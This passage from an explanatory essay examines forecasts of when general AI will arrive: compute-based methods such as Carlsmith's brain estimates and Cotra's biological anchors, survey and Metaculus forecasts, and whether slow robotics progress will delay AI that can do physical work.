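He gives most weight to the mechanistic method, which counts the signals that pass between neurons. The brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and an average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, so synapses receive 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to imitate the effect of each signal, the range is

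10¹³ × 1 = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

The functional method resembles Moravec's. It estimates the whole brain's computing power by scaling up from a part whose work software can already approximate, such as part of the visual cortex. Carlsmith trusts it less because nobody knows everything the visual cortex does, and the retina may not be typical of the brain.

The limit method uses physics to set a maximum. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. On its 20 watts, the brain can erase at most

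20 / (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

If every useful operation erases at least one bit, the brain cannot perform more operations than the number of bits it can erase. The communication method is based on how much information moves around the brain, but Carlsmith did not check those estimates.

He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, and that the chance of needing more than 10²¹ is less than 10%. These figures are estimates of what would be enough with the right software, and a cleverer design might need less. He warns that neuroscientists have no consensus, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures. A single neuron may do more computing than the mechanistic method assumes.

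In 2020 a chip that cost about $10,000 could do 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so ten of them, costing $100,000, would have matched Carlsmith's central figure. But nobody had the software to make general AI run on them. Producing that software means training a network, which takes far more computing than running one. One image-recognition network that Carlsmith mentions takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many.

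### Biological anchors

Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used his work in 2020 to forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive, based on the computing power needed to train it. She defined it as AI that would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, and pictured a system that could do almost everything a remote worker does. This is close to the computer-only definition of general AI, so her model doesn't include robot hands.

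Nobody knows how much training such a system needs, so Cotra took several guesses from biology, which she called anchors. Epoch AI lists six: a human lifetime, evolution, the genome, and three versions of a network about as powerful as the brain. The network versions use the formula

training FLOP = F × H × D,

where F is the computing needed to run the network for one second of its experience, H is the horizon in seconds and D is the number of training examples. The horizon is how long the network has to act before its trainers can tell whether a change to its weights helped. It might be a second for predicting a word, but months for running a business.

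Cotra expected an artificial network to be less efficient than the brain, so her central value for F was about 10¹⁶, ten times Carlsmith's figure. A network of that size would need roughly 10¹³ examples. The table uses these values for three sample horizons:

| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Approximate FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computing from birth to age 32 | 10²⁴ |
| Network, one-second horizon | 10¹⁶ × 1 × 10¹³ | 10²⁹ |
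| Network, one-hour horizon | 10¹⁶ × 3,600 × 10¹³ | 4 × 10³² |
| Genome | A network with as many weights as the genome has bytes | 10³³ |
| Network, one-year horizon | 10¹⁶ × 3 × 10⁷ × 10¹³ | 3 × 10³⁶ |
| Evolution | The computing of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 3 × 10⁴¹ |

The genome anchor assumes fairly few weights, about 750 million, but a horizon as long as a human generation, because whether a genetic change spreads depends on whether its carriers have surviving children. Almost all the computation in the evolution anchor comes from nematodes, tiny worms that vastly outnumber other animals with neurons. At a combined 10²⁵ FLOP per second, they would perform 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP in a billion years (3 × 10¹⁶ seconds).

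Cotra gave the three network anchors 65% of the weight between them, the genome and evolution 10% each, and the lifetime anchor 5%. The other 10% covered the possibility that all the anchors were too low. She then projected how much computing a developer could afford each year, from trends in spending, chip prices and the efficiency of algorithms. In a simplified version with constant growth,

years to wait = log(R / A) / log(g),

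where R is the requirement, A is what developers can afford now and g is the yearly growth factor. Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP in 2020. If general AI needs 10³⁵ and effective computing grows 3.6 times a year, the wait is 12 / 0.556 ≈ 22 years.

Cotra's full model, in which spending growth eventually slows, gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's review *Biological Anchors* (2022). In 2022 she moved her own median to about 2040, partly because she had adopted a lower threshold for transformative AI. She now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could speed up the remaining work. She also now thought that training with short horizons might achieve that automation.

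### Training beyond a lifetime's computing

AI developers have already passed the lifetime anchor. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second completes

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP

by the age of 30. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, or 20 and 500 times as much. Neither model was general AI. How far they passed the mark depends heavily on the figure for the brain:

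| Brain's FLOP per second | Total over 30 years | GPT-4's training | Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 2,000 times as much | 50,000 times as much |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 20 times as much | 500 times as much |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | One-fifth as much | 5 times as much |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 1/50,000 as much | 1/2,000 as much |

The brain may learn more from each operation than a language model does, which would fit with how few words a child needs to learn to talk. The brain also uses much of its computing for seeing and moving, so language and reasoning use only part of the total in the table, which would make the brain's advantage larger. But Grok 4 can recall more facts and use more languages than any person, so the two amounts of computing did not produce the same abilities.

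Another explanation is that Carlsmith's central figure is too low. A 30-year-old's brain would have to run at 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second to have done as much computing as Grok 4's training. That is five times the top of the range he finds plausible, but well below his upper limit, so the evidence does not rule it out.

The lifetime total also leaves out evolution. If evolution's main role was to find the brain's design, its closest counterpart is the research behind Grok 4, including the failed experiments. The figure for Grok 4 leaves out that research too. Counting all of evolution's computation would make the brain's total far larger than Grok 4's, but engineers can reason about designs instead of waiting for random mutations.

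All three explanations may be partly right. In any case, developers do not automatically get general AI by matching the computing a human brain does in a lifetime. This is weak evidence against Cotra's model as a whole, since she gave the lifetime anchor little weight.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thinks better numbers would not make the method work, because brains and machines use computing power too differently. He points out that the brain uses 20 watts, but nobody expects general AI to arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. People see that such a forecast would be absurd because they know something about how brains and chips use energy. He argues that a forecast based on computing power seems more sensible only because people know less about how brains and chips compute.

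Yudkowsky gives speed as one example of how neurons differ from computer chips. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain relies on huge numbers of neurons working at once. A chip can perform billions of steps a second, one after another. A fast machine can imitate many slow ones by doing their work in turn. The reverse is not always possible, because some steps need the result of the step before. Yudkowsky is therefore confident that someone who understood intelligence well enough could build a general AI that used less computing than the brain.

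In his view, the date depends on how much computing is available, how much engineers know, and how much computing general AI needs at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first. Since knowledge tends to accumulate, a forecast based on today's methods will usually overestimate the computing needed, and widening the range on both sides does not correct this bias. He also points out that a median of 2050, published in 2020, fits an old joke that forecasters always put human-level AI 30 years away.

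Defenders reply that the anchors are meant to give a rough bound, not an exact year. If training on the scale of evolution would be enough, developers should be able to build general AI by the time they can afford about 10⁴¹ FLOP, and any better method would only bring that date forward. The bound could be too low, because the animals also needed a world to live in, and simulating one would take extra compute. It is also loose, because the evolution anchor is about 10¹⁷ times the lifetime anchor, a gap that would take about 31 years to close at a growth rate of 3.6 times a year.

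The comparison with 20 watts is also somewhat unfair to Cotra. Developers have found that a network's prediction error falls fairly predictably as they use more computing to train it, so the amount of computing is some guide to performance. But the trend does not show how low the error must be for general AI. Cotra relied on the brain for that part of the estimate, and Yudkowsky's objection still applies to it.

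### How the forecast has fared

Cotra's model also depended on how fast effective computing would grow, which people can now check. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version that allowed for AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared its assumptions with Epoch AI's data for the years since 2020. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, applies the results to both versions:

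| Yearly growth | Assumed | Estimated from later data |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used for training | About 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective computing (the two multiplied) | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

At 10.7 times a year, closing a gap of 10¹² takes about 12 years instead of 22. Correcting only the assumption about algorithmic efficiency would cut the time to about 13 years, so that assumption accounts for most of the error. Crox's rerun of Davidson's model with the newer figures gives 2030.

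Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computing needed to match a 2012 network halved about every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving time of two to three years, because researchers can improve faster on a narrow task with a clear score. Later research found that efficiency improves faster on hard tasks, where more remains to be discovered. She had acknowledged spending less time on this part of the model than on any other.

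Alexander thinks the method held up well, even though the date was wrong. Developers made progress mainly by adding computing power and improving efficiency, and the new paradigm that Yudkowsky expected has not appeared. But Yudkowsky had also argued that general AI would come before the 2050s even if deep learning proved slow, because researchers would then look for a faster route. Alexander considers that reasoning basically right so far.

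Critics of this verdict point out that Cotra's model counted only the computing used in training, while reasoning models improve their answers by computing more as they work on a problem. Alexander regards the change as too small to matter over twelve powers of ten. Critics also object that if reasonable people can get either 2030 or 2050 from the same model, the result may depend more on their choice of inputs than on the brain.

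We can use the newer data to check the growth rates, which don't depend on biology, but not whether general AI needs 10³⁰ or 10³⁶ FLOP. Nobody can check that until someone builds it. Models trained largely to predict the next word can now complete tasks that take people hours, which is some evidence against the longest horizons. Alexander finds that the choice of anchors hardly affects the median anyway, because the high and low ones roughly cancel out.

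The dispute is partly about money. *Biological Anchors* puts Open Philanthropy's funds at about $20 billion, and a later forum post, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, claims that mistaken timelines such as Cotra's determined its funding. Sarma and colleagues find that the central estimates of models based on computing power now fall in the 2030s, but that the influential models still lack independent validation.

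## How physical ability enters forecasts of general AI

Cotra's model leaves out robot hands, so it can't show how much physical ability might delay general AI. People's direct forecasts are more useful for this question because some use a definition of general AI that includes physical work and others don't. If robots are the main obstacle, the forecasts that include physical work should have later dates.

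### One model car

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has two long-running questions about general AI, each with about 1,800 or 1,900 forecasters. In late October 2026, the median forecast was September 2027 for the "first weakly general AI system" and November 2030 for the "first general AI system".

The stronger question has four conditions, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces in full. A single system must:

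1. pass for a person in a two-hour conversation, using text, images and sound, with judges who are trying to expose it;
2. assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car, one-eighth the size of the real one, when given written instructions and suitable robot arms;
3. average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions in many subjects;
4. solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems, with one answer to each.

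Manifold, another forecasting site, also requires at least 75% in every exam subject. Metaculus seems to have dropped that minimum, since the February 2026 text in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* requires only the average.

The weaker Metaculus question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), leaves out robots. It requires a system to pass an easier conversation test and a test of common sense, score well on the mathematics part of the SAT (an American college entrance exam), and learn the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

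The two medians are 38 months apart, but not all of that gap comes from the model car, because the stronger question also has a harder conversation test and adds the programming problems. To isolate the effect of robots, Metaculus would have to ask the stronger question again without the car.

The gap has also been shrinking. In June 2026 Metaculus still put general AI in 2033:

| Date of the forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI | Gap |
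|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 68 months |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | 56 months |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | 50 months |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 38 months |

Over the year, the forecast date for general AI moved 31 months earlier. The date for weakly general AI first slipped by ten months, then ended the year only about six weeks earlier than it began. The slip is odd given how fast models were improving, and probably happened because some of the conditions are hard to meet for reasons unrelated to ability. For example, the system must have fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data, and the leading models have probably read many more. Somebody also has to run the tests. The date for weakly general AI is therefore a poor baseline for measuring how much time the robotics requirement adds.

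The robot condition is easier than it looks, because one successful demonstration is enough. Suppose the kit takes 500 separate actions, the robot gets each one right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the model. It would finish

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

of its attempts, or about one in 150. No factory would accept that, but the developers could film the one success and meet the condition. A confident and credible statement from them that their system meets all four conditions would also count.

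Metaculus's definition of general AI therefore falls between the computer-only and all-work definitions. A system could meet it years before anyone would trust that system to wash a family's dishes. This may help explain why forecasts for such questions have changed so much. Sarma and colleagues note that they have gone from about 50 years away to about five, even where the question includes a robot task.

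### A late date without robots

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a much later date for a definition with no physical work in it. The institute regularly questions a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records. In April and May 2026 it asked them about a system that:

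- is commercially available;
- outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation;
- costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The panellists forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

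The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that agreement never comes this century. Including it gives a chance of

0.80 × 0.50 = 40% by 2050, and 0.80 × 0.75 = 60% by 2065.

The chance reaches 50% somewhere in between, perhaps around 2057. This is only approximate, because the figures are medians of different people's answers.

The word "every" is a likely reason for such a late date. A system that beat the best lawyers, accountants and programmers would fail if it were only an average film editor. It would also fail if it cost too much, or if half the panel remained unconvinced. Robotics cannot be the reason, since a system could qualify without being able to hold a cup.

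The panel may also be underestimating progress in software. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert eight hours, and the median expert answered 2030. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so this forecast implies 2.4 doublings in a little under five years, or about one every two years. Before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, which doubled the record to 3 hours 6 minutes. A jump from a single model does not establish a rate, but the median expert had expected the record to reach only 3.4 hours by the end of the year.

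### Two questions, 56 years apart

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. By its definitions, both of its main questions include physical work. Some participants forecast "high-level machine intelligence", the point when machines can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast "full automation of labor", the point when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

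Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the newest results, which AI Impacts published in September 2026 from answers it collected in December 2024. The earlier dates for occupations come from Sarma and colleagues:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

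The order of the dates makes little sense. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Full automation of occupations should come no later than that of tasks, but the researchers put it half a century later.

Plumbing and surgery fall under both definitions, so physical ability doesn't obviously explain the gap. The definition in the question about occupations requires only that machines "could be built", although Sarma and colleagues describe the question as also requiring economic deployment. Some participants may still have imagined hospitals replacing their surgeons, which would take much longer than inventing a machine that can perform surgery. A question about occupations may also bring particular people and workplaces to mind, while "every task" sounds more abstract. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey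 are unsure why the gap is so large.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers to both questions, because earlier summaries showed only the one about tasks. Readers who see only that AI researchers expect general AI by 2042 get a very different impression from those who also see 2098. Even within one definition, how the question is asked can move the date by 10 to 15 years, according to Sarma and colleagues. For example, AI Impacts asks some people for the year by which the chance will reach 50%, and others for the chance by a given year.

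The newest survey is also a limited guide to expert opinion. About 10% of the invited researchers replied, and the analysis included 1,580 of them. People at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because the survey recruited through published research and these companies publish less than they used to.

A small poll of 103 AI researchers in October 2026 produced much earlier dates. The poll's definition of general AI was limited to performing intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% thought general AI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. But over half thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough, so some of them must expect the breakthrough soon or think it has already happened.

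Putting the larger forecasts side by side shows that the dates do not follow the amount of physical work:

| Forecast | Physical ability required | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | None | September 2027 |
| Metaculus, general AI | One model car, once | November 2030 |
| AI Impacts, every task | All physical tasks | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | None | 2050, if before 2100 |
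| AI Impacts, every occupation | All physical occupations | 2098 |

Different people made these forecasts at different times, so the table cannot show how much requiring physical work changes a forecast. Some forecasters may also expect general AI to solve robotics quickly, in which case adding that requirement would move their dates very little.

### Forecasts about robots

Direct predictions about robots vary widely too. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips for training and running robots, expects humanoids to have broad practical skills within a few years. Brooks expects humanoids with even minimal dexterity to take more than ten years to become profitable. He writes that it is "pure fantasy thinking" to believe that humanoids will do people's manual jobs as well as people do, and for less money, "any time within decades".

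Both men have a commercial interest. Brooks's company makes wheeled warehouse robots, and he describes investors asking why it bothers when humanoids will take over most human jobs in two years. Their forecasts also differ in what has to happen for them to come true. A robot might have broad skills in three years and still lose money for another ten because it works slowly, breaks down or needs a person to rescue it. Brooks thinks people underestimate this stage, and in a later post he argues that making something work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers. He describes a Waymo ride that left him somewhere other than his house after he had spent more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support.

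Metaculus users are closer to Huang's view. In Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning*, 112 forecasters gave a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video will be sold for less than $20,000 before 2030. 1X's home robot, NEO, already costs $20,000, so price probably isn't the main difficulty. A robot that learns to make a bed from a video but succeeds only half the time might still count.

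Optimists about AI in general are not always optimistic about housework. The forum post *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* cites Adam Jonas, a Morgan Stanley analyst known for aggressive forecasts, who expects general-purpose household humanoids to take about another decade. It also describes an expert panel that predicted in 2020 and 2021 that 47% of the time people spend washing dishes could be automated within ten years. The post points out that it is hard to say what automating 47% of dishwashing would mean.

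Forecasts that refer only to "robots" can also group together very different machines. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* (2026) finds that robots that mainly need to navigate already work commercially, delivering food and inspecting remote sites, while most industrial and household tasks are not yet at that stage. Investment is a poor guide to how close robots are to commercial use. State of AI's *Why we were wrong about humanoids* reviews a failed prediction about investment, which had assumed that funding would depend on commercial success. Investors kept funding humanoids before there was evidence that they would sell.

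LeCun's prediction is more about thinking than manual skill. He does not consider language models a viable route to human-level AI, because he believes a system has to learn how the world works from rich sensory data such as video. If he is right, computer-only general AI will also require a different kind of model. But that model could learn from cameras without dexterous fingers, so his argument does not support Brooks's.

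### Software first

Another group of forecasters expects computer-only general AI to arrive first and then speed up robotics. The argument has four steps:

1. AI systems will automate programming and AI research, which need no robots.
2. Automated research will make AI systems much better at thinking.
3. These systems will find better ways to design, train and manufacture robots.
4. So all-work general AI will follow fairly soon after computer-only general AI.

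The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, concentrates on the beginning of this sequence. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes a milestone called the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's original model forecast the milestone's date mainly from METR's time horizons. The milestone does not require a robot, so slow progress on robotic hands would not delay it.

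Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought have described the later steps as an "industrial explosion". At first, AI systems would tell human workers what to build and how. Later, robots would replace the workers and build more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar think such an economy could double its physical capacity about once a year using existing kinds of technology.

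How much this speeds up robotics depends on when computer-only general AI arrives. Suppose capable robots need N more years of work at today's pace, computer-only general AI arrives after c years, and it then makes robotics research s times as fast. The wait for capable robots is

c + (N − c) / s.

If N is 25, c is 5 and s is 3, the wait is 5 + 20/3, or about 12 years. But if computer-only general AI takes 24 years, the wait is 24 + 1/3 years, and the AI shortens it by only about eight months. So someone who expects computer-only general AI soon can agree with Brooks about the current pace of robotics and still expect good robots in the 2030s.

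### Whether AI research can speed itself up

The first step is largely right about the researchers' own work, because they write code, run it and read the results at a computer. But they also need chips, data centres and power stations, which people have to build. A million automated researchers would still have to share the existing chips, so they could think of experiments much faster than they could run them.

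It also takes a long time to find out whether a change to an algorithm improved a model, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, and researchers have to deal with unclear goals. The report describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that six years of AI progress, from 2018 to 2024, could be compressed into two. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20% and superforecasters 8%. The figure was 18% for scenarios in which AI does better than human researchers on month-long projects, so the forecasters thought a tripling of the pace was unlikely even then.

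The study's low estimates concern progress over the next few years, so they do not rule out a larger acceleration later. They still matter for robots, because s in the formula above depends on how much automated research speeds up progress.

### The pace of a laboratory

Robotics research involves physical testing, and chemistry laboratories offer some evidence of how much AI can speed up such testing. A self-driving laboratory uses software to choose experiments and machines to carry them out. In many recent ones, a language model writes the plan.

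In *Embodied Science Agents*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) write that a planner that knows chemistry only from text may choose a stirring speed that splashes the liquid or a heating rate that destroys an intermediate product. If something spills or an instrument fails, the planner can't detect it and the robot can't reason about it, so the experiment usually fails or a person has to step in. The machines also don't improve with practice, even after a thousand titrations, which are routine measurements made by adding one liquid to another drop by drop.

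Chen and colleagues built a system that closes part of this gap and tested it by treating water that contained a red dye. A language model planned the experiments, a two-armed robot handled the equipment, and a statistical method called Bayesian optimisation chose the settings from more than 200 million possible combinations. The method uses the results so far to estimate which settings look promising and which are still uncertain, then picks the next ones to try. After 15 rounds, the share of light that passed through the treated water had risen from 82% to 99.7%.

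The amount of dye is proportional to −log₁₀ T, where T is the share of light that gets through. This value fell from 0.086 with the first settings to 0.0013 with the best ones, so the best settings left 98.5% less dye in the water.

The experiment shows how software can save physical work, since the system chose settings well enough to avoid trying millions of others. But it still had to run all 15 rounds, and better reasoning would not have made the chemical reaction any faster. The experiment was also a single trial with a clear numerical goal. Finding out why a robot hand wears out after six months is harder to reduce to one number, and testing a repair may take six months.

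A rule from computing called Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of the limit. Suppose 70% of the time in a robotics project goes on thinking and programming and 30% on building and testing. If AI makes the thinking and programming 100 times as fast, the whole project becomes

1 / (0.30 + 0.70/100) ≈ 3.3

times as fast. Making the thinking infinitely fast would hardly change this. Halving the amount of building and testing would, because it would raise the figure to about 6.4. The software-first argument is therefore strongest if AI systems can avoid physical tests by predicting their results, and weakest where a prediction would itself need new measurements.

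Touch and friction are the hardest cases. An automated researcher could write a better simulator, but it would need data from real sponges and pans to work out how a wet sponge grips a burnt pan. A better learning method might need much less of this data, but nobody has yet shown that one could work without any. The robots that handle objects best today still learned from physical recordings.

However, collecting the data does not require good robots. A very capable AI system could hire thousands of people to wear gloves and cameras, and tell them which movements to record. The need for data is therefore a reason to expect some delay, but not necessarily decades.

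### Building enough robots

Once engineers have a good robot, they still have to build more of them, each with its own motors, gears and sensors. Yann Riviere, a professional forecaster in Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, says of the seven million jobs he has in mind that "you need a lot of robots".

If industrial and professional sales of humanoids doubled every year from about 7,000 in 2025, they would pass seven million a year in 2035, since

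7,000 × 2¹⁰ ≈ 7.2 million.

One robot might replace more or less than one worker. A robot that runs 20 hours a day works 140 hours a week, 3.5 times as long as a person with a 40-hour job. But if it takes three times as long as a person to do each task, it does a little more than one person's work, and if it takes ten times as long, it does about a third.

Production could grow faster than this. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* extends recent trends to 2031 and projects about 75 million humanoids, though it calls the method naive. Reaching that number from 7,000 would take more than a fourfold increase every year for six years. Small markets can grow that fast for a while, but growth can also stay slow for decades. According to Epoch AI, production of industrial robot arms grew steadily but slowly until expansion in China sped it up in the 2010s.

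These limits affect how many jobs robots do, not when the first general AI exists. If general AI is defined as the ability to do all work, a single robot that could do any physical job would meet the definition, even if building enough of them to change the economy took another 20 years.

### What each forecast assumes

Few of these forecasts make the full four-step argument that general AI is distant because the missing abilities depend on slow advances in robot hardware, touch sensing or neuroscience.

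Brooks's forecast about humanoid robots depends on slow progress in robot hands and touch, so it is directly relevant to general AI that can do all work, including physical work. It would be relevant to general AI that only does computer work only if thinking required a dexterous body. His forecast about humanoids could be right either way. Huang agrees that robots lack important skills but doesn't think they will be slow to gain them.

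The late date given by the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2050, depends on mental abilities developing slowly, or on the cost and breadth that the definition demands. It does not rely on the hardware part of the argument, so it is not evidence that robots will delay general AI. LeCun's view also concerns mental abilities. He thinks general AI requires a new way of learning from the senses, but not better fingers or a full account of the brain.

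The Metaculus question about general AI requires only enough physical skill to build one model car. It will be good evidence about robots only when building the car is the last condition left to meet. The AI Impacts questions require all physical skills, but their answers are 56 years apart, which shows that a question's wording can affect forecasts more than researchers' beliefs about robots do.

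In the software-first forecasts, all-work general AI still needs better robots, but the forecasts don't assume that robotics will continue at its present pace. Their dates for robots therefore depend on their dates for computer-only general AI. A forecast based on the past pace of improvement in robot hands is probably too late if automated research arrives in the next few years, but automated research that doesn't arrive until 2050 can't improve the robots of the 2030s.
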